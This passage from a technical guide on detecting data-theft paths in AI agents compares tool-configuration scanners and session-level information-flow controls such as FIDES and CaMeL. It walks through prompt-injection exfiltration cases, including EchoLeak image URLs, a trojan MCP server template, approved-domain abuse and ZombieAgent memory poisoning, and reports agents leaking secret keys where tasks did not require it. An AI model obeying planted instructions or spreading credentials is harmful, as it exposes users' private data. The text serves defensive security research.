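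A toxic-flow warning could fall into either group, depending on what the reviewer asks. It is usually easy to check whether the agent has the three kinds of tool, but whether an attacker could really get the data out depends on limits that may not appear in any tool description.

In another test, reported in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), MCP-scan missed 116 of 120 malicious servers. It detected the other four through their poisoned descriptions. This result applies to the scanner's other checks, because toxic-flow analysis assumes that servers are honest.

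### Scanners that disagree

Disagreement between two scanners can reveal a possible error even when the right answer is unknown. For example, the MCP project publishes a demonstration server called server-everything, which has a wide range of abilities. Cankurt reports that *mcp-audit* found three toxic combinations on it, while *owasp-mcp-scan* lists it as clean.

Scanners also disagree widely. Chen and colleagues found clear inconsistencies between scanners in their study of MCP servers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the public registry for the agent OpenClaw. VirusTotal pools the results of many antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill tells the agent to do. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per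 cent were flagged by only one and 468 by all three. These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, because the scanners look for different things. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, so they have an interest in this reading, but the overlap is small however the disagreements are interpreted.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked similar scanners on the same registry against human judgement. Two experienced annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and marked those that deserved human review.

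| Scanner | Flags the annotators agreed with | Skills needing review that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The annotators still wanted a review of about 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result from all three scanners was only weak evidence that a skill was safe. The rates come from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and they may not hold for the whole registry.

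Many false alarms involve the same elements as a toxic flow. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills and examined the causes of their errors. Access to passwords or local data accounted for 36 per cent of the false findings they examined, and nearly half of these were ordinary use of a service. For instance, one detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued it.

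Yang and colleagues could not test Agent Scan because its analysis runs on a closed remote service. They also left out skills with honest intentions but potentially harmful behaviour, because the detectors don't distinguish these from malicious ones. The study therefore gives no error rate for the skills most like the tools in a toxic flow.

Two-role rules can produce many false warnings. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, publish security scans of the 163 scientific skills they maintain. In the latest report, 28 of the 34 critical findings came from rules that fire when a skill reads an environment variable and also contacts the network. Most of the skills involved read their own access key and call their own service, which the maintainers call a systematic false positive. They also checked the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan and confirmed none.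 They are judging their own work, but the skills are public, so anyone can repeat the check.

Another rule about data theft found a real problem in the library, which the maintainers fixed. But the three rules can't distinguish sending data to the service that owns it from sending it to someone else.

### A warning on nearly every setup

Suppose 1,000 people scan their agents, and 20 of them have a theft path that they would want to close if they knew about it. The scanner warns all 20, and also 900 of the other 980. Before the scan, each person had a 2 per cent chance of being among the 20. After a warning, the chance is

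20 / 920 ≈ 2.2%

The reviewer learns almost nothing from the warning, even though the scanner missed nobody and all 920 agents it flagged may really have the three roles. Only the 80 people who got no warning learn much. If the scanner had warned just 98 of the 980 people without a real problem, the chance of a real problem after a warning would be 20 / 118, or about 17 per cent, which would justify a closer look.

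Real scanners can come close to the first case. Any agent with an unrestricted shell meets the three-role rule, and most coding agents have one. *owasp-mcp-scan* flagged nine of 12 popular servers. It flagged the Slack server because it can read and post messages, but a Slack server has to do both to be of much use.

When malicious skills are rare, a larger share of warnings are false. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best detector caught 93 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. The registry studied by Koc and colleagues classified only about 0.3 per cent of its skills as malicious. At that rate, 100,000 skills would include 300 malicious ones. The detector would block 279 of them along with about 6,300 harmless skills, so only about 4 per cent of the skills it blocked would be malicious.

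People who get mostly useless warnings stop reading them. Koc and colleagues cite studies in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed their tools' warnings.

An early version of toxic-flow analysis for Android apps produced few false warnings. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) describes Kirin, which checked an app's requested permissions before installation and rejected dangerous combinations. One rule covered apps that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because together these permissions would let an app eavesdrop. The rules flagged ten of 311 popular apps. Five had dangerous functions, and the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions they requested.

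Half of Kirin's warnings were about acceptable apps, but there were only ten to review. The rules were practical because few apps needed the combinations they forbade. Coding agents routinely read strangers' text, open private files and use the network, so a similar rule rejects far more of what people want to use.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a 10 per cent ceiling on "effective false positives" from Google's code checkers. These are warnings that a developer sees but takes no useful action on, even if they are technically correct. By this definition, a toxic-flow warning is an effective false positive if the owner reads it and accepts the risk. In the example above, 83 per cent of warnings would be effective false positives even from the more selective scanner. To get below 10 per cent, a scanner would have to stop repeating warnings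 that its users have already considered, and most methods of sorting warnings try to do something like this.

### Severity and ignored codes

The simplest method is to show only the serious warnings. By default, *mcp-audit* fails an automated build only for findings rated high or critical. TOXIC-007, its rule for an agent that can read Git repositories and use the network, is rated medium, so it wouldn't fail the build by itself, even though it is the rule that most resembles the GitHub theft. The rating depends on the types of tool involved, so it stays the same even if the repositories contain salary data.

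A high rating also doesn't mean that a warning is likely to be right. In Cankurt's audit, Cisco's scanner rated 25 of its 27 warnings high, and five of those were genuine concerns. One of the two rated low was also genuine, so a reviewer who hid the low ratings would have missed one of the six real findings. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Cisco's skill-scanner, using a language model, failed to block malicious skills 200 times. In 119 of those cases, it had found something wrong but rated it too low.

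A user can also tell a scanner to ignore a particular code. Ignoring TF001 in MCP-scan would hide every data-leak flow, including any through tools the user connects later. The list of ignored codes also wouldn't show whether a colleague thought that the labels were wrong, that a firewall blocked the path or that the risk was worth taking.

An exception for named tools, with a written reason, suppresses far fewer warnings. For the eight-tool agent, the user might accept the combination of fetch and read_file because the file server can open only a folder of published documents. The warnings about read_inbox would remain. If someone later gives the file server access to the whole disk, a person or program has to check the written reason to see that the exception no longer applies.

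### Baselines and new paths

A baseline records the current state so that later scans can detect changes. The `pin` command in *mcp-audit* stores a digital fingerprint of each server's configuration, and later scans give a high-severity warning if the fingerprint changes. This avoids repeated warnings about unchanged configurations, but it treats the original setup as trusted, so if nobody reviewed that setup, an open theft path becomes part of the baseline.

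A path can also become more dangerous, for example when someone makes a repository public, without changing the configuration and therefore the fingerprint.

However, many changes to tool definitions are harmless. When Cankurt ran MCP-scan on the 33 servers, the scanner reported that every server had changed its tool definitions between two requests. All 33 changes looked harmless on review, and they made up most of the scanner's 37 findings.

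Records of past decisions go out of date too. Kassis and colleagues reviewed a scan from July 2026 with 817 findings. By late August their library had nine more skills and the report had 988 findings. They had not yet reviewed the new report.

When a scanner shows only new paths, its warnings depend on what it counts as a path. Suppose the user of the eight-tool agent has accepted its risks and then connects read_payroll, a private-data holder. The agent already had three sources and two sinks, so the new tool adds 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 triples, and a scanner that compares triples reports them. A scanner that gives one warning for the whole agent reports nothing new, because the agent already had tools in all three roles. The user accepted the possible loss of some email and files, but gets no warning that an attacker could now steal the payroll as well.

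### Grouping and build failures

A long list is easier to handle if the scanner groups warnings by the tool to remove. For the eight-tool agent, this reduces twelve triples to two entries, fetch and send_mail. Grouping also exposes mistakes that several warnings share. The 28 critical findings in the scientific library had essentially one cause, so a reviewer who saw them together could deal with them all at once.

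The drawback is that one decision covers paths with different consequences. If the user dismisses the whole fetch group because the files are harmless, they dismiss the path from read_inbox to fetch too. A list of tools to remove can also make the user overlook the other possible repair, which is to disconnect the two private-data holders.

The strictest method is to block code changes that trigger a warning. A company can do this with *mcp-audit*, which returns an error code when it finds something at or above a chosen severity. The check covers only what the build machine can access, which normally includes the configuration stored with the project but not the servers each developer has added to a personal copy of Cursor. It therefore misses flows between a project server and a personal one.

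The scanner also offers a check before a developer saves a change to the project's history, but it runs only if the change includes a JSON file. If a remote server adds a tool that can send data out, no file in the project changes, so the check doesn't run. Even when a scan runs, a missing permission can make the upload to GitHub's security page fail without any message, and the empty page looks like a clean result.

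If blocking makes the build fail for nearly every useful agent, developers will look for a way past it, and the quickest are to raise the severity threshold or ignore the warning code. Builds then pass again with the same paths still open. The *mcp-audit* developers suggest starting with a check that fails only on high-severity findings and tightening it once the team has dealt with those. This works for mistakes that a team can fix once, such as a password left in a configuration file. It works less well for a toxic flow that the team needs for its daily work, because the team has to restrict a tool or record an exception before the build can pass.

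## What does tracking labels during a session add to a scan of the configuration?

A configuration scan warns about a theft that an agent's tools make possible, even if no session ever combines the three roles. A host that tracks labels on data while the agent works can wait to intervene until a session combines them.

### How labels travel

The technique, called information-flow control, dates back to the 1970s. Microsoft divides it into three steps: labeling the data, carrying the labels along, and checking them before each action.

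Each tool result gets a trust label and a secrecy label, like those GitHub's server attaches. Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the strictest label of each kind, as in AgentArmor, so a summary of a stranger's bug report and a private file is labeled both untrusted and private.

The host can't see which parts of the context shaped a model's output. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start from the cautious assumption that everything the model writes derives from everything in its context. The host then needs only one running label for the conversation:

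new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the latest result

The symbol ⊔ means "take the stricter value of each label". When the model generates a tool call, the host compares the running label with a rule for that tool, then allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user.

### Two sessions with the same eight tools

Suppose the eight-tool agent's host has one rule, which forbids outbound calls while the context is both untrusted and private. When the session starts with the user's request, the context is trusted and public.

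In one session, the user asks for a summary of open crash reports, to go to a public mailing list.

| Call | Labels of the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| get_time | Trusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| send_mail, to the list | | | Allow |

In another session, the user asks whether a private notes file already mentions the newest bug report. An attacker filed that report and included an instruction for the agent to email the notes to an outside address.

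| Call | Labels of the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| read_file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allow |
| send_mail, to the attacker | | | Block |

A configuration scan gives the same warning in both cases because the tools are the same, while the session check stops only the theft. The check doesn't have to recognise the planted instruction, and switching to fetch doesn't help the attacker because fetch is also a sink.

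The rule only covers theft, so a planted crash report could still make the agent send the mailing list a phishing link, which contains no private data. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that allows consequential calls, such as sending mail or making a payment, only from a trusted context. That would stop the phishing link, but it would also block the honest summary, because the agent wrote it after reading strangers' reports.

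### Label creep

A running label can only get stricter. One web page makes the whole context untrusted for the rest of the session, however harmless the page was. Researchers call this label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it label explosion. In the eight-tool agent, a single call to read_inbox sets both labels, because the inbox is private and strangers can put text in it. After that, the agent needs approval to load a web page or send mail, including a reply to the message it just read.

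Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark AgentArmor's developers also used. Using GPT-4o, they compared a simple agent, whose model reads every result, with FIDES, their remedy for label creep. The completion rates below are unweighted averages over the benchmark's four environments, in runs without attacks.

| Agent | Checks before calls | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
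|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Simple | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks that the simple agent completed. Completion fell from 93 to 20 per cent on the Slack tasks but didn't fall on the travel tasks, many of which use tools that the rules permit even in an untrusted context.

Labelling smaller pieces of the context reduces label creep but adds a risk of mislabelling. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), a label on the whole session misses nothing, while labels on single items are far more usable but depend on correctly identifying each item's sources. An attacker may be able to write text that obscures where an item came from, so that it gets too lenient a label.

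A host can also make exceptions, either by releasing a particular piece of private data (declassification) or by letting some untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose (endorsement). Each exception reopens a path, so the host has to make sure that an attacker can't trigger the exception. Microsoft's rule for Teams messages therefore lets private text go to new readers if the model chose the call in a trusted context, but checks the channel's members if the context was untrusted.

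### FIDES hides text from the model

FIDES stops the running label from getting stricter by keeping text out of the context. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the host fills in the contents.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send their three newest emails to a colleague on Slack. In Costa and colleagues' design, this takes three steps:

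1. The model calls the tool that reads email.
2. The host stores the emails and gives the model a name for them, such as #read_emails_0.
3. The model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name as the recipient and #read_emails_0 as the message.

The model never reads the emails, so they can't influence its choice of tool or recipient. The message is still untrusted, but a rule can allow sending it as long as the recipient is trusted.

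If the user wants a summary, FIDES passes the variable to a second model that has no tools and stores the answer in a new variable, which inherits the old one's labels. This is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change where the summary is sent.

Some tasks require the main model to know something about the text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any email that asks for a meeting, the model has to know whether an email asks for one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and show that to the main model. An attacker can then influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, although a false "yes" may still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

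With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the simple agent's. The difference was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the variables. With checks off, the extra machinery lowered FIDES's completion rate by only about 6 points with o1. Both models are old, so the loss may be smaller with a current one.

The zero in the table depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the labels were fitted to the attacks. The test therefore measures how well FIDES tracks labels, not how well anyone can assign them. FIDES also guarantees only that private data doesn't move directly to an outsider. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about that data.

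*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a less favourable result for FIDES's rules. Under a different enforcement system, an agent following them completed 33.2 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent under an alternative rule based on where data came from. Both kept the attack success rate below 1 per cent. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7 per cent. Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, so developers can test it on their own work.

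### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, chooses the agent's tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to do the task. A quarantined model without tools handles untrusted text when the program needs it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call.

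Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a call. In the session with the private notes, the program would fetch the newest report, read the notes, have the quarantined model compare them and show the user the answer. The program contains no call to send_mail, so the planted instruction can't make it send an email.

It is unclear how much label tracking reduces task completion. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that a defended agent completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended one. AgentArmor's developers had measured a much larger loss. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL, the rules blocked every attack but task completion collapsed, and without them some injections succeeded. The loss probably depends a great deal on the model and on how strict the rules are.

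One of the attacks that worked without the rules came from a task where the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's model couldn't predict what those instructions would be, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and whoever wrote the file could pick any of them. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were of this kind, as was AgentArmor's landlord case. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit of the whole approach, because the user has given the document control over what the agent does.

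CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. A planted instruction in the database went into a summary, and the coordinator put the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so untrusted text became trusted and changed which calls the agent made. Secrecy rules might have stopped the resulting leak, but the researchers ran the agents without them.

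The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data to the next agent separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was small for the strongest models. A user who splits the eight tools between two agents has the same problem if one sends summaries to the other without the labels.

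### Checking a plan before it runs

A complete plan also lets a host check labels before the first call. *SPA* (2026) goes through the plan step by step and works out the label each value would have. A step inherits labels from the data it uses and from the conditions under which it runs, so everything inside a loop over untrusted emails counts as untrusted. SPA accepts a tool call only if the resulting label satisfies that tool's rule. *CaMeLoT* (2026) similarly adds advance verification to CaMeL, whose own rules apply to one call at a time and can't easily express requirements on a whole run.

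Checks of an agent's plan fall between a configuration scan and a session check. They run after the user makes a request but before the agent acts, so they cover that one task rather than everything the tools allow. They suit agents that can write their plans in advance. An agent that has to read a bug report to decide what to do next can write only a partial plan.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) allows more freedom for such tasks. The main agent has a subagent do the reading and receives the answer in a labelled container that it doesn't open. The subagent's label gets stricter while the main agent's stays the same. The subagent may also call tools, though the rules restrict its calls after it has read untrusted text, whereas the dual LLM pattern gives the reading model no tools.

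### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also spread secrets when nobody is attacking it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MCPHunt* with eight non-malicious servers, ordinary requests and no planted instructions. They put fake access keys in files, databases and web pages, then recorded each case where a key the agent had read appeared in something it wrote elsewhere, such as a report or a shell command.

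Five models worked through 147 tasks under varying conditions, which gave 3,615 runs. The researchers published records of 6,786 runs: these 3,615, another 2,706 from tests of prompt warnings, and 465 from further experiments.

Some tasks require copying a key, such as duplicating an entire project. Li and colleagues therefore count a run as policy-violating only if the user asked for something that didn't need the key, such as a summary or a script. Violations occurred in 11.5 per cent of the relevant runs for GPT-5.2, 13.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, 27.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41.3 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7.

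The route mattered even more than the model. GPT-5.4 spread a key in 29 of the 39 runs where it copied data from a web page to local storage, but in none of the 39 runs where it only came across a key while doing something else. A web page arrives as one block of text, so the agent has to find and remove the key itself.

These runs aren't thefts. Many of the keys went into other files or databases on the same machine, and the servers didn't include email or cloud storage. But a key in a report may reach people who shouldn't have it. A three-role scan isn't designed to catch such leaks, while a session check can label the key private and track where it goes.

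Li and colleagues then tried adding warnings to the prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which a key spread, including runs where the task required it.

| Model | No warning | General privacy reminder | Explicit rules | Detailed rules with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

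A general reminder made little difference. Detailed rules cut GPT-5.4's policy-violating runs from 13.9 to 0.3 per cent in a larger set of tests, and it completed as many tasks as before. But MiniMax-M2.7 still spread keys in more than a quarter of its runs, so a developer can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

A guard outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Li and colleagues tested one with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web-page route, in 39 pairs of runs, each pair having one run with the guard and one without. The guard blocked 49 attempts to write a key, but a key still spread in 51.3 per cent of guarded runs, compared with 79.5 per cent of unguarded runs. The agent completed about as many tasks with the guard as without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the pilot covered one model and one route, and the two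 groups ran different versions of the code.

### When the text changes on the way

MCPHunt finds a key by matching its characters, which works for keys but not for a medical note that the model has reworded. A language model acting as judge checked a sample of 150 runs that the detector had passed and found some disclosure in 8 per cent, though none contained a complete key.

Cai and colleagues, in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool called NeuroTaint for data that changes form. They describe three cases that matching text doesn't reliably detect:

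- An agent rewrites a patient's confidential note in its own words and puts it in a report.
- A planted search result makes the agent send its findings to an attacker's address, although none of the result's text need appear in what it sends.
- An agent saves a confidential forecast in its memory and uses it in a report days later, in a session that has no record of where it came from.

NeuroTaint reads the log of a finished session. To detect reworded data, it compares the meaning of the source with the meaning of the text in the later call. To detect hidden influence, it replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and tests whether the model would still make the call. To track data through memory, it stores the labels alongside the saved notes.

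The team tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1 per cent and a recall of 93.5 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

In Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, a call that the model chooses after reading an untrusted page is itself untrusted, so the stricter rule would block the call in the search-result case. Cai and colleagues instead describe FIDES as matching known paths between labelled tools, and report that it misses that case. The running label also covers rewording, because it doesn't depend on whether any particular text moved. The drawback is false alarms from label creep, which NeuroTaint can reduce by checking whether a source influenced a call. The memory case is a gap for any check whose labels disappear when the session ends.

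NeuroTaint also can't stop a theft, since it runs after the session. It can show a company which source led to which call, and it adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of work to the audit.

### Invariant's rules and its hybrid claim

Invariant Labs, the company that named toxic-flow analysis, also checks sessions with Guardrails, a set of rules that a proxy enforces between the agent, its model and its MCP servers. A developer turns them on by changing the addresses that the agent connects to. The same rules work on recorded and live sessions, and the live monitor checks before and after every tool call (Invariant Labs' code repository has an example).

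A typical rule forbids the agent to email anyone outside the company after it has read the inbox. In Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, the operator `->` links an earlier result to any later call, so the rule still applies if the agent calls get_time in between. But the operator matches only the order of events, so the rule fires whether or not the email contains anything from the inbox. Li and colleagues write that guardrails like these check single calls and don't track data between them, but only the second claim is right for this rule.

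Such rules are also easy to get wrong. One rule in Invariant's announcement is meant to catch mail to addresses outside ourcompany.com, but its pattern tests only the first character after the @ sign. It would stop mail to evil.com but let through mail to attacker.com, because "a" is one of the letters in "ourcompany".

When Invariant Labs introduced toxic-flow analysis in July 2025, it called the method "hybrid" and said it could combine static information about an agent's tools with data captured while monitoring agents in production. Snyk Labs repeated this the same day. Neither announcement explains how the production data would change the graph, and the preview they released scanned the configuration.

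Records of real sessions could improve a scan by showing that a tool returned strangers' text even though its description didn't suggest it. The scanner could then add the missing role. Removing a role because the records show no such text would be much riskier, since a stranger could file a bug report tomorrow even if every report so far came from a colleague.

### Choosing between them

| | Configuration scan | Session check |
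|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the agent runs | Before each tool call |
| Coverage | Everything the listed tools allow | The calls that the agent makes through a host with the check |
| Cost | Labelling the tools once, and again when they change | A check on every call, often with extra model calls |
| Lost tasks | None until the user removes or restricts a tool | Tasks that a rule blocks, even when there is no attack |
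| Labels needed | The roles of each tool | Labels for each result, and rules for each sink |

Comparing labels takes almost no time, but many session checks also use a model to judge the text. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small local model to inspect text before it reaches a tool or the agent's memory, and sends difficult cases to a larger one. This added 0.69 seconds to each harmless case and let 37 of the 38 harmless cases through. Of 88 attacks, 11 still succeeded.

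*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) carries labels through the work of several agents. On harmful requests, it added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds, and the attack success rate fell from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent. Agents completed 89 to 92 per cent of harmless tasks on the four benchmarks with the defence and 94 to 97 per cent without it. Both systems let some attacks through because they rely on a model for part of the judgement, whereas a fixed rule applied to correct labels gives the same answer every time.

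Limited coverage is a practical problem for session checks. The experimental support for them in GitHub's Copilot CLI, for example, covers only some of the tools on GitHub's own server and no other MCP servers. A scan can include a server as soon as that server lists its tools.

Both methods depend on the same tool labels, but a wrong label affects them differently. Suppose a labelling model fails to recognise search_issues as an untrusted source. The scan still warns about the eight-tool agent, because fetch and read_inbox are also untrusted sources. But the session check treats the planted bug report as trusted. After the agent reads the notes, the context is private but not untrusted, so the rule lets the email go to the attacker. If the model instead gives a tool a label it shouldn't have, the scan may give one unnecessary warning, while the session check may interrupt the user every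 day.

A host therefore needs a safe way to treat tools that nobody has labelled. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add labels gradually while unlabelled tools keep working. Microsoft suggests cautious defaults that treat a tool's results as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world and as private if it requires a login. With these defaults, most useful agents would reach the strictest label after a call or two. A scan can show which tools complete a possible theft path, so the user can label those properly first.

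## Which exfiltration paths can a labelled tool graph not represent?

Even when every tool is labelled correctly, a tool graph omits parts of the system through which data can leave (exfiltration). It has no node for the program that displays the agent's answers or for the people who read them, and it describes the agent only as it was during the scan. Adding nodes or labels, or scanning again, can close some of these gaps but usually produces more warnings.

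| What the graph lacks | Example | What would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A node for the host | The chat window loads an image from an attacker's address | A sink node for each host that does this |
| The right kind of label | An approved web service also has the attacker as a customer | A label for who can read what arrives there |
| Time | A planted instruction waits in the agent's memory, or a server changes | A memory node, and repeated scans for some changes |
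| Other agents and people | The user clicks a link that contains private data | Nodes for the other agents and for the user |
| Content | Harmless records reveal a secret when combined | Nothing at the level of tools |

### The host sends the data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can read its user's email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a stranger could steal them by sending the user one email, even though Copilot couldn't send email on its own. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the planted email made Copilot add an image to its answer, with private data in the image's web address. The program that displayed the answer requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited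 it.

Copilot's tools included untrusted sources and private-data holders, but the sink was the display. Since none of the tools was an obvious sink, a rule that requires all three roles for a warning could have passed Copilot as safe.

Messaging apps open the same gap when they preview links, as Slack did in the customer-feedback attack. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw had this problem by default when used through Telegram, and that one line in OpenClaw's settings turns the previews off. The problem keeps returning in new products, and Cyber Security News (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS loaded remote images automatically. According to Checkmarx, a software-security company, Google's Gemini refuses to display external images, while Microsoft didn't commit to fixing the same behaviour in Copilot Chat. Two people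 with identical tools can therefore face different risks if they use different hosts.

A scanner can cover this by adding a display node, labelled as a sink, for every host that loads outside images or previews links. This takes one label per host, and the scanner already matches each configuration file to its host. An update or a changed setting can make the label wrong.

Adding the display as a node changes the repair advice. For the eight-tool agent, one of the smallest fixes was to disconnect fetch and send_mail. On a host that loads images, this leaves two sources (search_issues and read_inbox), two private-data holders (read_inbox and read_file) and the display, which make 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 triples. To remove them, the user has to turn off image loading as well, or disconnect read_inbox and read_file instead of fetch and send_mail. An inbox reader alone now triggers a warning, because it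 is both a source and a private-data holder. EchoLeak showed that this warning is correct, but a great many people would get it.

Hosts also write logs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests on agents whose gateway, the program that passes on their tool calls, records every argument in a plain file. A later request to check recent logs can make the agent repeat passwords from earlier calls. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, found sensitive data in tool arguments or logs in over 65 per cent of scenarios in which the answer to the user contained none. A scanner can treat the log as shared storage and apply the private-data holder label to any tool that reads it. Whether the log is also a sink depends on who else can open it, which the tool list doesn't show.

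### Instructions from the server's maker

Toxic-flow analysis assumes that servers are honest. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) tested a dishonest one by adding fewer than 25 lines to the example weather server from the official MCP documentation. They added a tool named send_research_data, which posted whatever it received to a web address, and a prompt template, which is a ready-made request that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools. The template asked for personalised weather advice and presented the user's bank balance as useful for recommending a taxi or a bus.

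Croce connected this server and a legitimate server for the bank Monzo to Claude Desktop, then chose the template. Claude looked up the balance of Croce's own account and sent it out with the location and time. Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call, including the last, and the attack relies on users approving requests that seem to be part of the weather advice. The set-up took under two hours.

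A scanner could label the balance tool as a private-data holder and send_research_data as a sink. But strangers don't write weather forecasts, so if the agent had no other tools, there would be no untrusted source and the three-role rule wouldn't apply. The server's maker planted the text in a template, which a scanner would miss if it read only the list of tools.

One remedy is to treat everything a server supplies about itself, including descriptions and templates, as an untrusted source. Every agent with at least one server then has a source, so the three-role rule becomes a two-role rule and produces more warnings. Limiting the label to servers whose makers the user doesn't trust would avoid most of the extra warnings, but someone has to decide which makers to trust.

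Labels for sinks have the same weakness. The maker of a dishonest server can record the arguments of any call the server receives, so the server doesn't need a separate tool for sending data. Planted text could lead the agent to include the bank balance in an ordinary forecast request, and a scanner that relied on the description of get_forecast would find no sink. Labelling every tool on an untrusted server as both a source and a sink is therefore safer.

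### Approved destinations that an attacker can use

The GitLost attack showed that a tool limited to approved destinations is still a sink if strangers can read what arrives there, and a list of domain names doesn't include that information.

Willison describes a planted email that made the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. Superhuman let the assistant display images only from approved sources, but one of these was the Google domain that hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there, and a form can store data sent in an image request. Superhuman fixed the flaw after it was reported.

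An attacker can also steal data through the product maker's own domain. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* examines a setting that limited Claude's network access to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's. Attackers can have Anthropic accounts too, so a planted instruction could make Claude upload the victim's files to the attacker's account on an allowed domain.

Even an email to the agent's own user, who already has the data, can leak it to an attacker. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its user emails without approval, and those emails could contain external images. Opening one could send data to an attacker in the same way as EchoLeak.

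A better label would record whether outsiders can have accounts at a destination, read what arrives there, or relay requests through it. Outsiders may be unable to do any of these on a company's private server, but they can do all three on Google, Microsoft and GitHub, which are the destinations most users want to approve. The scanner would have to keep the sink label for those destinations unless the host also checks the account, form or repository. The extra label would therefore remove few warnings, though the remaining ones would be correct.

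These labels can also become outdated. The list of approved domains for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, included one whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agents produce. A repeated scan could catch this case if it looked up who owns each approved domain, which a scan of tool descriptions doesn't do.

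### Instructions that wait in memory

Radware's *ZombieAgent* attack on ChatGPT planted instructions in one conversation and stole data in another. The victim shared a file with ChatGPT, and hidden instructions in the file made ChatGPT save new entries in its memory. In every later chat, those entries made ChatGPT read further instructions in an email from the attacker before answering the user. OpenAI had tried to prevent such attacks by disabling memory in any chat that had already used connected services such as Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the services afterwards. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025.

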